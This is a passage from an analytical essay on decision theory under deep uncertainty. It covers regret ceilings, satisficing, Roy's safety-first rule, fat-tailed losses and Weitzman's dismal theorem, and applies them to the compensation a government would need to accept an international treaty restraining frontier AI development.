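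Analysts can relax the standard by requiring restraint to stay under the ceiling in, say, 90 per cent of simulated windfalls. The flat transfer the government needs then depends on how they choose the simulations. It is about 800 if they spread the windfalls evenly between 10 and 1,000, and about 530 if they spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Their choice has the same effect as a probability distribution, even if they don't think of it as one.

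*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* raises the concern, about work on the Colorado River, that analysts often sample uncertain factors evenly and independently when the factors may be linked. This can change which policies look most robust. For AI, fast progress might make both a windfall and a breakout more likely, in which case a simulation that varied the two independently would contain too few futures with both.

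The Bureau of Reclamation's scenarios all assumed that irrigated farmland would shrink. The Bureau later accepted that plausible futures should include growth, because the world will need more food. Its model also left out the Gila River, a tributary of the Colorado, and the detailed system of water rights in the upstream states.

Running more simulations does not help if the model lacks the mechanism that matters most. If Li Gan's study of computing power had left out the chance that safety research also speeds up work on stronger models, it would have missed nearly all of the regulator's regret. A model of an AI treaty could omit something equally important that nobody has thought of yet.

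Even a good model may not settle the choice, because the government must set the ceiling on regret and simulations cannot determine what it should be. With a payment of 200 made only if the windfall occurs, restraint meets a ceiling of 100. Developing also meets it, since its largest regret is exactly 100. If the government lowers the ceiling to 50, developing fails and restraint passes with a windfall payment of 250. If it raises the ceiling to 120, developing passes and restraint needs a payment of only 180.

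Some governments may not want a robust option. Lempert and colleagues accept that people unhappy with their present position may care more about a rare chance of a huge gain than about doing reasonably well in most futures. A poor country that sees frontier AI as its best chance of catching up with rich ones could reasonably take that view and might reject a payment that leaves it 100 short of the windfall.

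## Satisficing, which asks whether an outcome is good enough

A country that hopes to catch up with richer ones may care more about reaching a certain standard of living than about falling short of the best possible result. A government that satisfices sets a minimum standard for outcomes, called an aspiration level, and accepts an option that meets it. Unlike a ceiling on regret, this level applies to the outcome itself.

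The American economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people calculate expected values when they face complicated choices. Simon suggested a much simpler payoff, worth 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. Someone selling a house might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. One of Simon's rules is to look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If k is the aspiration level, the option a must meet this condition:

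W(a, s) ≥ k in every state s

Suppose a government sets a floor of −20. Developing fails because it leads to −100 under loss of control. The worst outcome of restraint is −40 + T, so compensation T of 20 is enough to reach the floor. For any floor k above −100, the compensation needed is k + 40. A payment of 20 made only on breakout would work equally well. If the probability of breakout is 20 per cent, this would cost the other countries 4 on average.

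The satisficing price doesn't depend on the size of the windfall, or on how far below the floor the loss from developing falls. Adding the state of lasting misery, which lowered the maximin price from −60 to −960, leaves the satisficing price at 20. But adding conquest by a rival, where restraint leads to −500 + T, raises it to 480. Opponents of a treaty can therefore still raise the price by adding a far-fetched disaster, but supporters can't lower it that way.

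If the transfer is below 20, neither option meets the floor. Simon expected people in this position to lower their aspiration level or look for new options. He informally tested students and friends with a problem whose payoff depended heavily on an uncertain event. They disliked an option that offered "very large profit or ruin" at unknown odds, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. A treaty with payments on breakout is this kind of option.

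### A shortcut or a standard

Satisficing may be a shortcut for people who can't work out the best option, or a standard of right choice that would hold even for someone with unlimited time to think. Simon mostly had the shortcut in mind. One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000, even if both prices were satisfactory. Simon replied that sellers often have to answer each offer before seeing the next. A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best price to hold out for, which is the sale price they could expect if they waited another day and chose well after that. Without those probabilities, the seller can start high and adjust as offers come in. A government that receives a series of offers for restraint could do the same.

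Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than 60 years of research on such shortcuts. They conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities, but can do better when nobody can list all the possible states or when the best option is too hard to compute. Frontier AI probably meets the first of these two conditions, since nobody can be sure that the payoff table includes every possible state.

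They recommend testing decision strategies against one another on new cases. This is hardly possible for long-term policy. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that the methods are recent and their long-run results have yet to appear. They also note that Simon's shortcut saves effort when searching through options one by one, whereas a policymaker often has all the options in view. A government choosing between developing AI and restraining it has only two options, so it needs a better reason to satisfice than saving effort.

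Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) argue in *What Makes a Good Decision?* that people should often satisfice because they cannot know some things about the world, however well they can calculate. Their example is a student choosing a college. The student could score each college on its biology department, social life and so on, weight the scores and add them up. But the scores may be wrong, the weights may change as the student grows up, and nobody can predict a bad roommate. The college with the highest total may not be the one most likely to still be satisfactory if some of these guesses are wrong.

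Schwartz and colleagues call their alternative "robust satisficing". The decision-maker first decides what would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of conditions. Info-gap theory is one way to make this precise.

### How wide is a range of conditions?

The simplest measure is the number of states in which an option is satisfactory. With a floor of −20 and no transfer, developing and restraint each pass in three of the four states. They stay tied until the transfer reaches 20, when restraint passes in all four. But officials could break the tie by splitting breakout into two states, secret and open. Restraint would then fail in two of the five states and developing in only one, so the government would develop even though it had learned nothing new.

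Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a serious difficulty. A measure of how many states an option covers behaves like a probability distribution in which the states are equally likely, and people turn to robust satisficing because they don't trust such distributions.

Analysts can count probability distributions instead of states, and call an option robust if its expected value is satisfactory under a large share of the distributions that the evidence allows. The same problem may arise here too. If a government thinks the true chance of loss of control is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 25 per cent, its overall estimate is already 15 per cent, and it might as well use that figure.

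Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that perhaps none of the distributions is correct, because the evidence supports only the whole set. The size of part of the set would then not be the probability that it contains the correct distribution. They are unsure how persuasive this is, and note that writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct distribution to find. The reply doesn't work for states of the world, since exactly one of those will turn out to be true.

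Simon's stricter rule avoids the difficulty because an option that is satisfactory in every state remains so however officials divide the states up. The figure of 20 therefore does not depend on hidden probabilities, although someone still has to decide which states to list.

### Why the level should be fixed

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a government should count the conditions under which an option is good enough, rather than those under which it is best. They compare the choice to an election in which each probability distribution is a voter. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy and its supporters divide evenly between them, taxes alone win with 40 per cent, against 30 per cent for each version. Officials could defeat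 an AI treaty in the same way by listing two versions that differ only in their inspection arrangements.

If voters can instead approve every option they find satisfactory, supporters of one version will usually approve the other too. This protects the result only if the standard for approval doesn't depend on what else is on the ballot. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual practice in robust decision-making of defining "satisfactory" by regret. They use a fixed level instead, which also answers Chernoff's objection. The crash programme that raised the minimax-regret price from 100 to 125 has no effect when the floor is −20, because the programme falls below the floor and restraint still needs 20.

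Their other argument for a fixed level, which Gan's study also illustrated, is that an unavoidable catastrophe involves no regret but is still a catastrophe. This seems the better argument for AI, because votes can't split when there are only two options, and Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some voting method with no threshold might be better than approval voting.

### Safety-first and undefined expected values

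When losses have no limit, no option is satisfactory in every state, so none passes Simon's strict rule. A government can then use the safety-first rule, which the economist A. D. Roy proposed for investors in 1952, and choose the option whose outcome is least likely to fall below a set minimum.

This rule still works when expected value is undefined, because it ignores how large the payoffs are. The analyst adds up only the probabilities of the outcomes below the floor, and the total is always between 0 and 1. In the Pasadena game, for example, a player loses more than 10 if the first head comes on toss 6, 8, 10 or any later even toss. The chance of this is

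1/64 + 1/256 + 1/1,024 + … = 1/48

or about 2.1 per cent, in whatever order anyone adds the terms. Contagion also disappears, because a one-in-a-million chance of playing the Pasadena game can change the chance of falling below the floor by at most one in a million.

The Cauchy distribution gives a price. Suppose that restraint leaves a country exposed to AI developed elsewhere, so that its payoff is a standard Cauchy amount plus T. With a floor of −10,

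chance of falling below the floor = 1/2 − arctan(10 + T)/π

Without a transfer, the chance is about 3.2 per cent. The transfer that restraint needs depends on the chance that the government will tolerate:

| Tolerated chance of falling below −10 | Transfer needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | −3.7 |
| 1% | 21.8 |
| 0.1% | 308 |
| 0.01% | 3,173 |

Roy's own rule picks the option with the lowest chance of falling below −10, without setting a maximum tolerated chance. If developing had a payoff of the same shape centred on 29, its chance of falling below −10 would be 0.8 per cent, and restraint would need a transfer of 29 to match it. If the payoff from developing were twice as spread out, a transfer of 9.5 would be enough.

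The version of robust satisficing that counts probability distributions lacks this advantage. It still requires a satisfactory expected value under each distribution, so it fails wherever expected value does.

Safety-first sometimes needs only the order of the probabilities. In the payoff table, with a floor of −20, developing falls below the floor under loss of control, and restraint falls below it under breakout. If breakout is more likely, as with the probabilities used so far, sufficient compensation is 20. If loss of control is more likely, the government would pay 20 for the agreement. Officials who can't agree on either probability may still agree on which is larger, but if the two are close, a small change of opinion that reverses their order moves the price by 40.

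### Gambling to reach the level

Safety-first can encourage recklessness in a country that starts below its aspiration level. Suppose a poor country needs a payoff of 50. Without a transfer, restraint never provides that much, while developing provides it only in the windfall state, which has a probability of 10 per cent. Davies, in *Rethinking Risk*, treats risk as the probability of not achieving one's aspirations, and by that definition restraint is the riskier option for this country. A transfer of 50 would reverse its choice, because restraint would then provide at least 50 in every state except breakout.

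Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, reports that the economist Harry Markowitz saw this taste for gambling as a limitation. Arzac disagrees. The paper argues that taking a risk may be better than staying below subsistence, and cites supporting research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. That defence is weaker for frontier AI, because other countries would share the loss if the gamble failed.

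According to Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, Roy's original rule also required the investor's expected final wealth to be no lower than the disaster level. They find that without this condition, an investor following the rule can end up chasing a target with heavily leveraged bets. A government that turns to safety-first because expected value is undefined has to drop the condition, and so loses its protection against such bets.

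### What a floor leaves out

Satisficing can permit a choice that is worse in every state. With a floor of −150 and a transfer of 350, developing and restraint are both always good enough, so the government may develop even though restraint would leave it better off whatever happened. The philosopher Michael Slote accepts a similar conclusion and thinks it can be rational to sell a house for a good price when a higher one is available at no extra trouble. Mogensen and Thorstad instead suggest treating robust satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that the government can discard dominated options on other grounds. Roumasset's *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023) offers a similar rule, "lexicographic safety first", in which safety comes before other goals but doesn't replace them.

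A more serious fault is that −21 and human extinction count equally as falling below a floor of −20. A government could add a second floor for the worst disasters and tolerate only a much smaller chance of falling below it. Simon's scheme allows this, since payoffs can take three values, such as win, draw and lose. But with heavy tails, a second floor requires a much larger transfer. In the Cauchy example, a transfer of 21.8 leaves about a 0.03 per cent chance of falling below −1,000. Reducing that to 0.01 per cent takes a transfer of about 2,183. Measuring the average shortfall below the floor would not help, because it is infinite for a Cauchy distribution.

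Arzac objects to any fixed limit on the chance of ruin. A government with a limit of 1 per cent would refuse a 1.1 per cent chance of ruin whatever it stood to gain, which contradicts the axioms of expected utility. Arzac proposes maximising expected value after subtracting a fixed penalty for ending up below the floor. In the payoff table, with the usual probabilities and a floor of −20, sufficient compensation is 29 without a penalty. It falls by 1 for each 10 added to the penalty until it reaches 20, and then stays there. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only when the expected values exist.

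### Who sets the level

All these amounts depend on a number that someone has to choose. Raising the floor in the payoff table by one unit raises sufficient compensation by one unit. The problem is old in insurance. Borch's *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance* quotes an earlier writer, Guldberg, who left the acceptable probability of ruin to subjective judgement or outside conditions. Arzac agrees that no particular limit is right in advance.

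A defender of satisficing can answer that some levels are better justified than others. Clark, in *Allais Paradox*, reports the economist Maurice Allais's view that prudent people first set a maximum loss. Arzac, following Roy, puts the floor at the point where people would have to drastically change how they live or do business, as in a bankruptcy. These views suggest a few candidate levels for a government.

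The survival of the state is the least demanding standard for setting the floor. If the state could survive any loss up to 60, the floor would be −60, and the government would give up 20 for the agreement. Defence and finance ministries could estimate the largest survivable loss, though both might be tempted to exaggerate how fragile the country is.

If the floor were set at present living standards, it would be 0, the value of life without frontier AI, and sufficient compensation would be 40. Outsiders could check this level against published statistics. A legislature would be a natural body to set it, because its members answer to the people whose living standards are at stake. But the legislature would need to fix the date at which living standards are measured. In Simon's account, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find, so a country that grew used to the transfer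 might later regard the same sum as too little.

Parity with rivals is a poor choice of satisfactory level. Under breakout, a government that had kept developing would end up at −10, so restraint would need a transfer of 30 to do as well. But if every country lost everything under loss of control, developing would still preserve parity, and a government that cared only about parity would find that outcome satisfactory.

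A government can set more than one minimum level. Simon proposed a separate floor for each member when a group decides, or for each aim when the aims have no common measure. A health ministry could set one floor and a defence ministry another, and an agreement would have to meet both. This may be more realistic than the payoff table, which puts money and security on one scale. It also makes agreement harder, because each extra floor can rule out a deal. For example, a cash transfer would not satisfy a defence ministry whose floor concerned the country's ability to resist a rival after breakout.

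A government could also announce a higher level than it needs so that it receives a larger transfer. Tying the level to something observable, such as average income in a stated year, limits this exaggeration for living standards. It works less well for survival, because much of the evidence about a state's weak points is secret.

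## Whether the extremes of gain and loss have limits

A government that sets a fixed minimum for acceptable outcomes can choose an option without knowing how far below that minimum an outcome might fall. Most other rules need some limit on the extremes, so it matters whether unlimited gains and losses are a real possibility or only a mathematical one. Economists have debated this mainly in the context of climate change, where the worry is unlimited loss.

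### An unknown spread

The economist John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that small changes in what people know can decide whether expected utility exists. ("CRRA" stands for constant relative risk aversion.)

Let c be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Suppose the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/c, and its expected value is

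−e^(s²/2)

This is finite for any known s. But people usually have to estimate s from past data. If they begin with no firm view of s and then see n observations, the weight they should give to a very large s falls roughly as 1/s^(n+1). After ten observations, the figures look like this:

| Spread s | Expected loss of utility, e^(s²/2) | Weight, 1/s¹¹ | Loss × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 |
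| 5 | 270,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 |
| 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 50 billion |

The last column eventually grows without limit, so expected utility is minus infinity. With a thousand observations, the weights would fall faster, but at some larger value of s the loss would still start to grow faster than the weights fall.

When the standard deviation of a normal distribution is unknown, predictions follow a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. With ten observations, the chance of a result five estimated standard deviations below the centre is about 1 in 3,700. Treating the estimated standard deviation as exact would give 1 in 3.5 million.

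The upper tail gets fatter too. If risk aversion is below 1, the same calculation gives an expected utility of plus infinity. Two officials who use the same data but different values for risk aversion could therefore get expected utilities of plus infinity and minus infinity.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, extends this result to a wide range of distributions. He asks how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. An extra unit is worth most when people have almost nothing, so the answer depends on the chance of extreme poverty. If consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero, the amount is infinite no matter how much data people have.

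To get a finite answer, Weitzman adds a level of consumption below which people die. The level depends on λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. Under the dismal theorem, for any finite amount of data, the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as λ grows. Weitzman puts λ at about 100 for an individual, so a person would give up roughly 1 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. For civilisation, λ is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much.

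With a risk aversion of 2, utility measured from death is 1 + λ − 1/c, which equals λ at today's consumption. A 0.5 per cent chance that all life ends therefore costs 0.005λ. The largest share of consumption, w, that people would pay to remove that risk satisfies

1/(1 − w) = 1 + 0.005λ

| λ | Consumption at which people die, as a share of today's | Share they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101 | 33% |
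| 1,000 | 1/1,001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 1/10,001 | 98% |

Weitzman gives the 83 per cent figure. The other rows show why removing the infinity does not determine the price, which still depends on what Weitzman calls "parameters that we really do not understand".

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen threats whose worst cases might be comparable to those of climate change, but considers climate change the most critical, partly on intuition. His stated test is how much people know about each threat. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike from orbits and past collisions. Natural selection has tried countless combinations of genes, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops will overrun wild plants. There is no similar record for AI systems more capable than people, so by this test they are at least as critical as climate change.

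### How fat the tail must be

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail alone is not enough to make expected utility infinitely negative. If the chance that consumption falls below a share x of today's level is proportional to x^a for small x, expected utility is finite as long as risk aversion is below a + 1.

To estimate a, Nordhaus examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 per cent in 11 per cent of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1 per cent. He estimated a at about 4.2 for all these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. Even with the lower figure, expected utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 3.4, which is higher than economists normally assume.

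This evidence is reassuring about wars and collapses in commodity prices, but it has little bearing on losing control of AI, because every country in the sample survived and most could still trade with the rest of the world. Weitzman's dismal theorem also assumes a much heavier tail, in which the logarithm of consumption, rather than consumption itself, follows a power law. Any risk aversion above 1 then makes expected utility infinite.

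Nordhaus has a better argument against treating near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. If near-zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were 10 to the power of minus one million, and few people would agree to that.

Treating a loss as infinite would not help a government choose between policies that both risk it. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, points out that cutting emissions might also lead to catastrophe, by causing a depression and then a nuclear war. This is unlikely, but if the loss were infinite, any positive probability of it would give both cutting and not cutting emissions an infinite expected loss. Restraint on AI has the same problem, since a rival could break an agreement to limit AI and then lose control of its own system. Rendall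 concludes that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter.

### Millner's partial defence

Millner sorts the objections to Weitzman's theorem into three groups in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). Some critics think the theorem is irrelevant to policy, some doubt that the tails are so fat, and some reject the utility function. Millner finds only the third objection convincing.

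Critics in the first group note that people may place an infinite value on the first guaranteed unit of future consumption without wanting to give up everything for the future. Once they have set aside a certain amount, the next unit has a finite value. Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee any amount. If consumption falls as 1/T^d at a very high temperature T, and the probability density of T falls as 1/T^g, expected utility is finite only when

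g > 1 + d × (risk aversion − 1)

With g = 2 and a common assumption that d = 2, the expected loss is finite only if risk aversion is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of damage, d = 6.7, it must be below 1.15. To make an infinite expected loss finite, a policy therefore has to raise g, which means making the probability of extreme outcomes fall faster as they get worse. An AI treaty that only halved the probability of every extreme loss would leave g unchanged, so the expected loss would still be infinite.

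Millner observes that Weitzman's power-law tails depend on what people assume about the spread before they see data. Another standard method assigns larger spreads an initial weight that falls exponentially, which Millner says makes the tails thin. They are thinner than a power law, but not thin enough in Geweke's example, where the expected loss grows with the spread s as e^(s²/2) and soon overtakes the exponential decline. The initial weight on large spreads would have to fall much faster to keep the overall expected loss finite.

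A physical limit on warming doesn't guarantee a limit on losses either, because consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. Millner notes that the usual damage formulas imply that some consumption would remain even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

A utility function with a lower limit removes the infinity, but a society's total can still be unlimited even when each citizen's utility is limited. In a version of Millner's example, half the citizens value zero consumption at −2, a quarter at −4, an eighth at −8 and so on. Each group adds −1 to the average, so with infinitely many groups the average is minus infinity. No country has infinitely many citizens, but a few extremely cautious ones could still dominate the total. A survey that missed them would badly underestimate what the country should pay.

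### Which possibilities to count

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus, despite their different conclusions, both accept that nobody can put a reliable probability on a collapse of civilisation from climate change. Weitzman includes the possibility in his analysis because the chance might not be negligible, while Nordhaus leaves it out until someone can estimate it. Dethier therefore sees their disagreement as one about method, in which practical and ethical reasons count as well as data.

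One of Nordhaus's practical reasons is that governments can act on their best current estimates and revise the policy when surprises arrive. This reason is weaker for AI if the first serious failure leaves no chance to revise the policy.

Dethier adds that analysts should treat poorly understood catastrophes consistently. If they give climate change a fat tail because its worst outcomes are uncertain, they may have to give AI a much fatter one. Counting several such risks can lower the value of preventing any one of them, because removing the risk from AI is worth less to a country that expects a nuclear war to destroy it anyway. By the same standard, a government that counts speculative losses from AI should also count speculative gains.

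### Settlements that reproduce

Wilkinson models a future in which gains and losses both have heavy tails. The model starts at a date so distant that we can learn nothing specific about later events from present evidence. If humanity survives until then, people may live in settlements scattered across space. As the universe expands, the settlements drift so far apart that nothing in one can affect another.

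Each settlement has some chance every year of founding a new one and some chance of dying out. Humanity ends only if every settlement dies out separately. The value of this future is the settlements' combined years of survival multiplied by the value of an average year. An average year's value may be positive, if people flourish, or negative, if they live in misery, and Wilkinson starts by assuming the two are equally likely.

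If settlements reproduce exactly as fast as they die out, the tail parameter is 0.5, so a total a hundred times as large is only ten times as rare. The expected gain and expected loss are then both infinite.

The two rates are unlikely to be exactly equal, but uncertainty about them has a similar effect. Suppose settlements die out faster than they reproduce, by a margin of δ per year. One settlement then leads to an average of 1/δ settlement-years, which is 100 if δ is 1 per cent and 10,000 if it is 0.01 per cent. If δ is equally likely to be anything between zero and 1 per cent, the average across those possibilities is infinite.

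As with the Pasadena game, if a government gives this model even a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the expected value of the whole future is undefined, whatever happens earlier. Wilkinson notes that the government then cannot even use expected value to conclude that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

If developing and restraining AI led to the same distant future, a government could ignore that future and compare the options on everything else. But losing control of AI might prevent humanity from reaching it. The two options would then give different chances of a future with unlimited value, and that value would not cancel out of the comparison.

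### Replies to the settlement model

One reply is that people may assign zero probability to anything they know to be false. This seems reasonable for the Pasadena game. People could invent infinitely many games and will play only finitely many, so perhaps a government can know that nobody will ever play that one. To dismiss the settlement model in the same way, the government would have to know that humanity will die out before the distant date, or that settlements cannot keep spreading. Wilkinson thinks either claim would be overconfident.

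Physics might still limit the total. Wilkinson answers that nobody knows whether it does, and that the model requires only some chance that the total exceeds any given size, not that the total be infinite. A single physical event might also be able to destroy every settlement at once, but there is some chance that no such event is possible, and that chance is enough to make the expected value undefined.

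A known physical limit would make the average finite, though not necessarily small. Suppose the model has a probability of one in a million, its tails begin at a value of 1, and gains and losses both stop at 10²⁰. With a tail parameter of 0.5, the gains add about 5,000 to the expected value and the losses subtract about 5,000. If the limit on gains were four times as high, the gains would add about 10,000. A government would need to know both limits quite accurately to rely on the result.

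A government's best reply is that it doesn't have to accept Wilkinson's premise of impartiality, under which a life counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Governments mostly act for their own citizens and give less weight to the distant future. If the number of settlements grows by an average of 1 per cent a year and a government discounts their value by 2 per cent a year, their total discounted value is finite.

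In later work, Weitzman argues that discounting gives less protection if the right rate is uncertain and might be close to zero, because the expected damage can then be very large. A government can avoid this problem by fixing the rate as a matter of policy. Some citizens will object that a fixed rate neglects their descendants, but a treaty price has to reflect somebody's priorities, and stating the horizon at least makes those priorities visible.

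### Limits for a single state

If a government counts only the next century, say, it excludes the distant settlements but not every extreme. Whether losses within that period have a limit depends largely on how the government values extinction. Millner notes that Weitzman's framework in effect judges a society by its average utility, which can fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. In reality, people would die before consumption fell that far.

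Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which values a population at

number of people × (average utility − α)

where α is a fixed level of utility above that of a life barely worth living. A population of zero has a value of zero, so extinction costs the value of the people who would have lived, which is finite over a fixed period. Lasting misery could be worse than extinction, but it too has a limit if the population, the period and the badness of each year all have limits.

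Jones's figures suggest rough limits for present citizens. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and at most 7 with unlimited consumption. Wealth can therefore add at most 1 per year of life, while extinction would take away 6. By this measure, a government using minimax regret would pay for an agreement. If AI also doubled lifespans, each year people now expect to live would become two, together worth up to 14. The largest gain would then be 8, which exceeds the loss of 6, so the same government would ask for payment instead.

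A state that counts only its own citizens over a fixed period can probably calculate an expected value for developing AI, if it sets some limit on how bad a life can be. In this respect, the failure of expected value is mostly a theoretical problem. Weitzman's narrower objection still applies, because the answer depends on ethical choices that climate or AI data cannot settle.

### Which rules need a limit

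Some rules depend on these limits more than others. Suppose restraint yields exactly T, while developing has the 1/v² tails used earlier, each with a probability of 10 per cent. An analyst first sets the cut-offs for both gains and losses at 1,000, then raises one of them to 10,000. The safety-first government in the last row chooses the option less likely to fall below −20.

| Rule | What must have a limit for a finite price | Change in price with a higher cut-off for gains | Change in price with a higher cut-off for losses |
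|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The average gain and the average loss | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Maximin | The losses under each option | 0 | −9,000 |
| Minimax regret | The gap between the options, in both directions | +4,500 | −4,500 |
| Safety-first | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but in this example they depend far more on the cut-offs than expected value does. Maximin cannot rank the options if both risk unlimited loss, whereas minimax regret only needs a limit on how much their outcomes can differ in the same scenario.

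Strict satisficing, unlike safety-first, needs a limit on losses, because restraint must meet the floor in every state. Robust decision-making needs a limit if an agreement must keep regret below a ceiling in every simulated future, but not if it must do so in only, say, 90 per cent of them.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Nordhaus suggests a practical test, using the example of planners who decide how far buildings must stand from an earthquake fault. They first plan for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the required distance levels off, rare earthquakes matter but the planners still have an answer. If it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

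A government could apply the same test to how much it would give up for restraint. It should raise the cut-offs for gains and losses separately, since raising them together can hide the problem. If the amount barely changed, the dispute over unlimited extremes would be unimportant in practice.

Researchers can also estimate how fat a tail is. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) did this for estimates of the damage caused by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of the three climate-economy models tested did not support Weitzman's theorem. The third did at low discount rates, and a collection of published estimates gave it qualified support. Dethier objects that such tests use the models whose assumptions Weitzman criticises. A similar test for AI would face the same objection, because the results would depend on which disasters and windfalls the modellers had included.

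Some evidence about AI would narrow the range of possible gains and losses. Studies of laboratories, hospitals and power supplies could show what would slow the gains from more capable systems. Research on how people might lose control of AI could show whether the likely result is a temporary disaster, extinction or something worse. Neither would establish a strict upper limit, but a government could use both to justify its cut-offs to the other parties.

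## Whether restraint is the safe option

A government can agree on limits for its gains and losses and still be wrong about which option is the cautious one. In the payoff table, maximin favours restraint because the worst outcome of restraint is −40 and the worst outcome of developing is −100. Both figures are assumptions. A rival that breaks the agreement might do more damage than the −40 reflects, or someone else might lose control of AI while the government holds back. The table also sets life without frontier AI at zero, which may be too high.

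### A rival that breaks the agreement

Restraint makes sense for the U.S. or China only if it is confident enough that the other is holding back too, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences bad enough for the cheater, that each country is better off complying.

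*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much detection that would take. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause research on stronger AI models while continuing safety research. The follower normally advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. It has less to pick up as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

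During the pause the leader's visible lead stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to reach the leader's frozen position, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

- If both pause, each gets 2.5.
- If one advances secretly and the other doesn't respond, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.
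- If both advance, each gets 1.0.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Suppose inspectors uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month, and the other country has w months in which a finding is still useful. The cheat then escapes with probability e^(−mw), and otherwise ends up in an open race. Compliance pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)), so m ≥ 0.383/w

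Monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Each gains 1.5 more from a joint pause than from a race and won't pay more than that for monitoring, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
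| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race has a value of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and remains worthwhile until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. A country that started cheating after that could not catch up before a planned 36-month pause ended. Doubling the original monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start.

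These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan has no evidence for how much countries value survival and strategic control, and assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and, at the original cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible. The shrinking response time is a more robust result because it appears in every version where the countries have any time to respond.

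Cautious governments would not sign Gan's agreement without a transfer. Signing at the start yields 1.64 if the rival complies, but −0.26 if the rival cheats and inspectors miss it (0.6 minus 0.86 for monitoring). Refusing guarantees 1.0. A government using maximin, or satisficing with a floor of 1.0, would therefore need a transfer of 1.26 to sign. Under minimax regret it would need only 0.31, because refusing also risks forgoing 0.64 if the rival complies. Gan's payoffs already average over the chance of catastrophe, so these transfers reflect only caution about the rival.

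Monitoring does little to reassure a government that ignores probabilities, because it makes cheating not worth the risk but still possible. With the least monitoring needed to deter a rival, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

The damage from a breakout may also grow during a pause. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario and policy proposal, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year might take a day.

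Suppose this raised the loss from restraint under breakout from 40 to 90. A maximin government would then pay only 10 for the agreement instead of 60. A satisficing government with a floor of −20 would ask for 70 instead of 20. The minimax-regret price would stay at 100, because missing the windfall would remain the larger regret until the loss from breakout passed 310.

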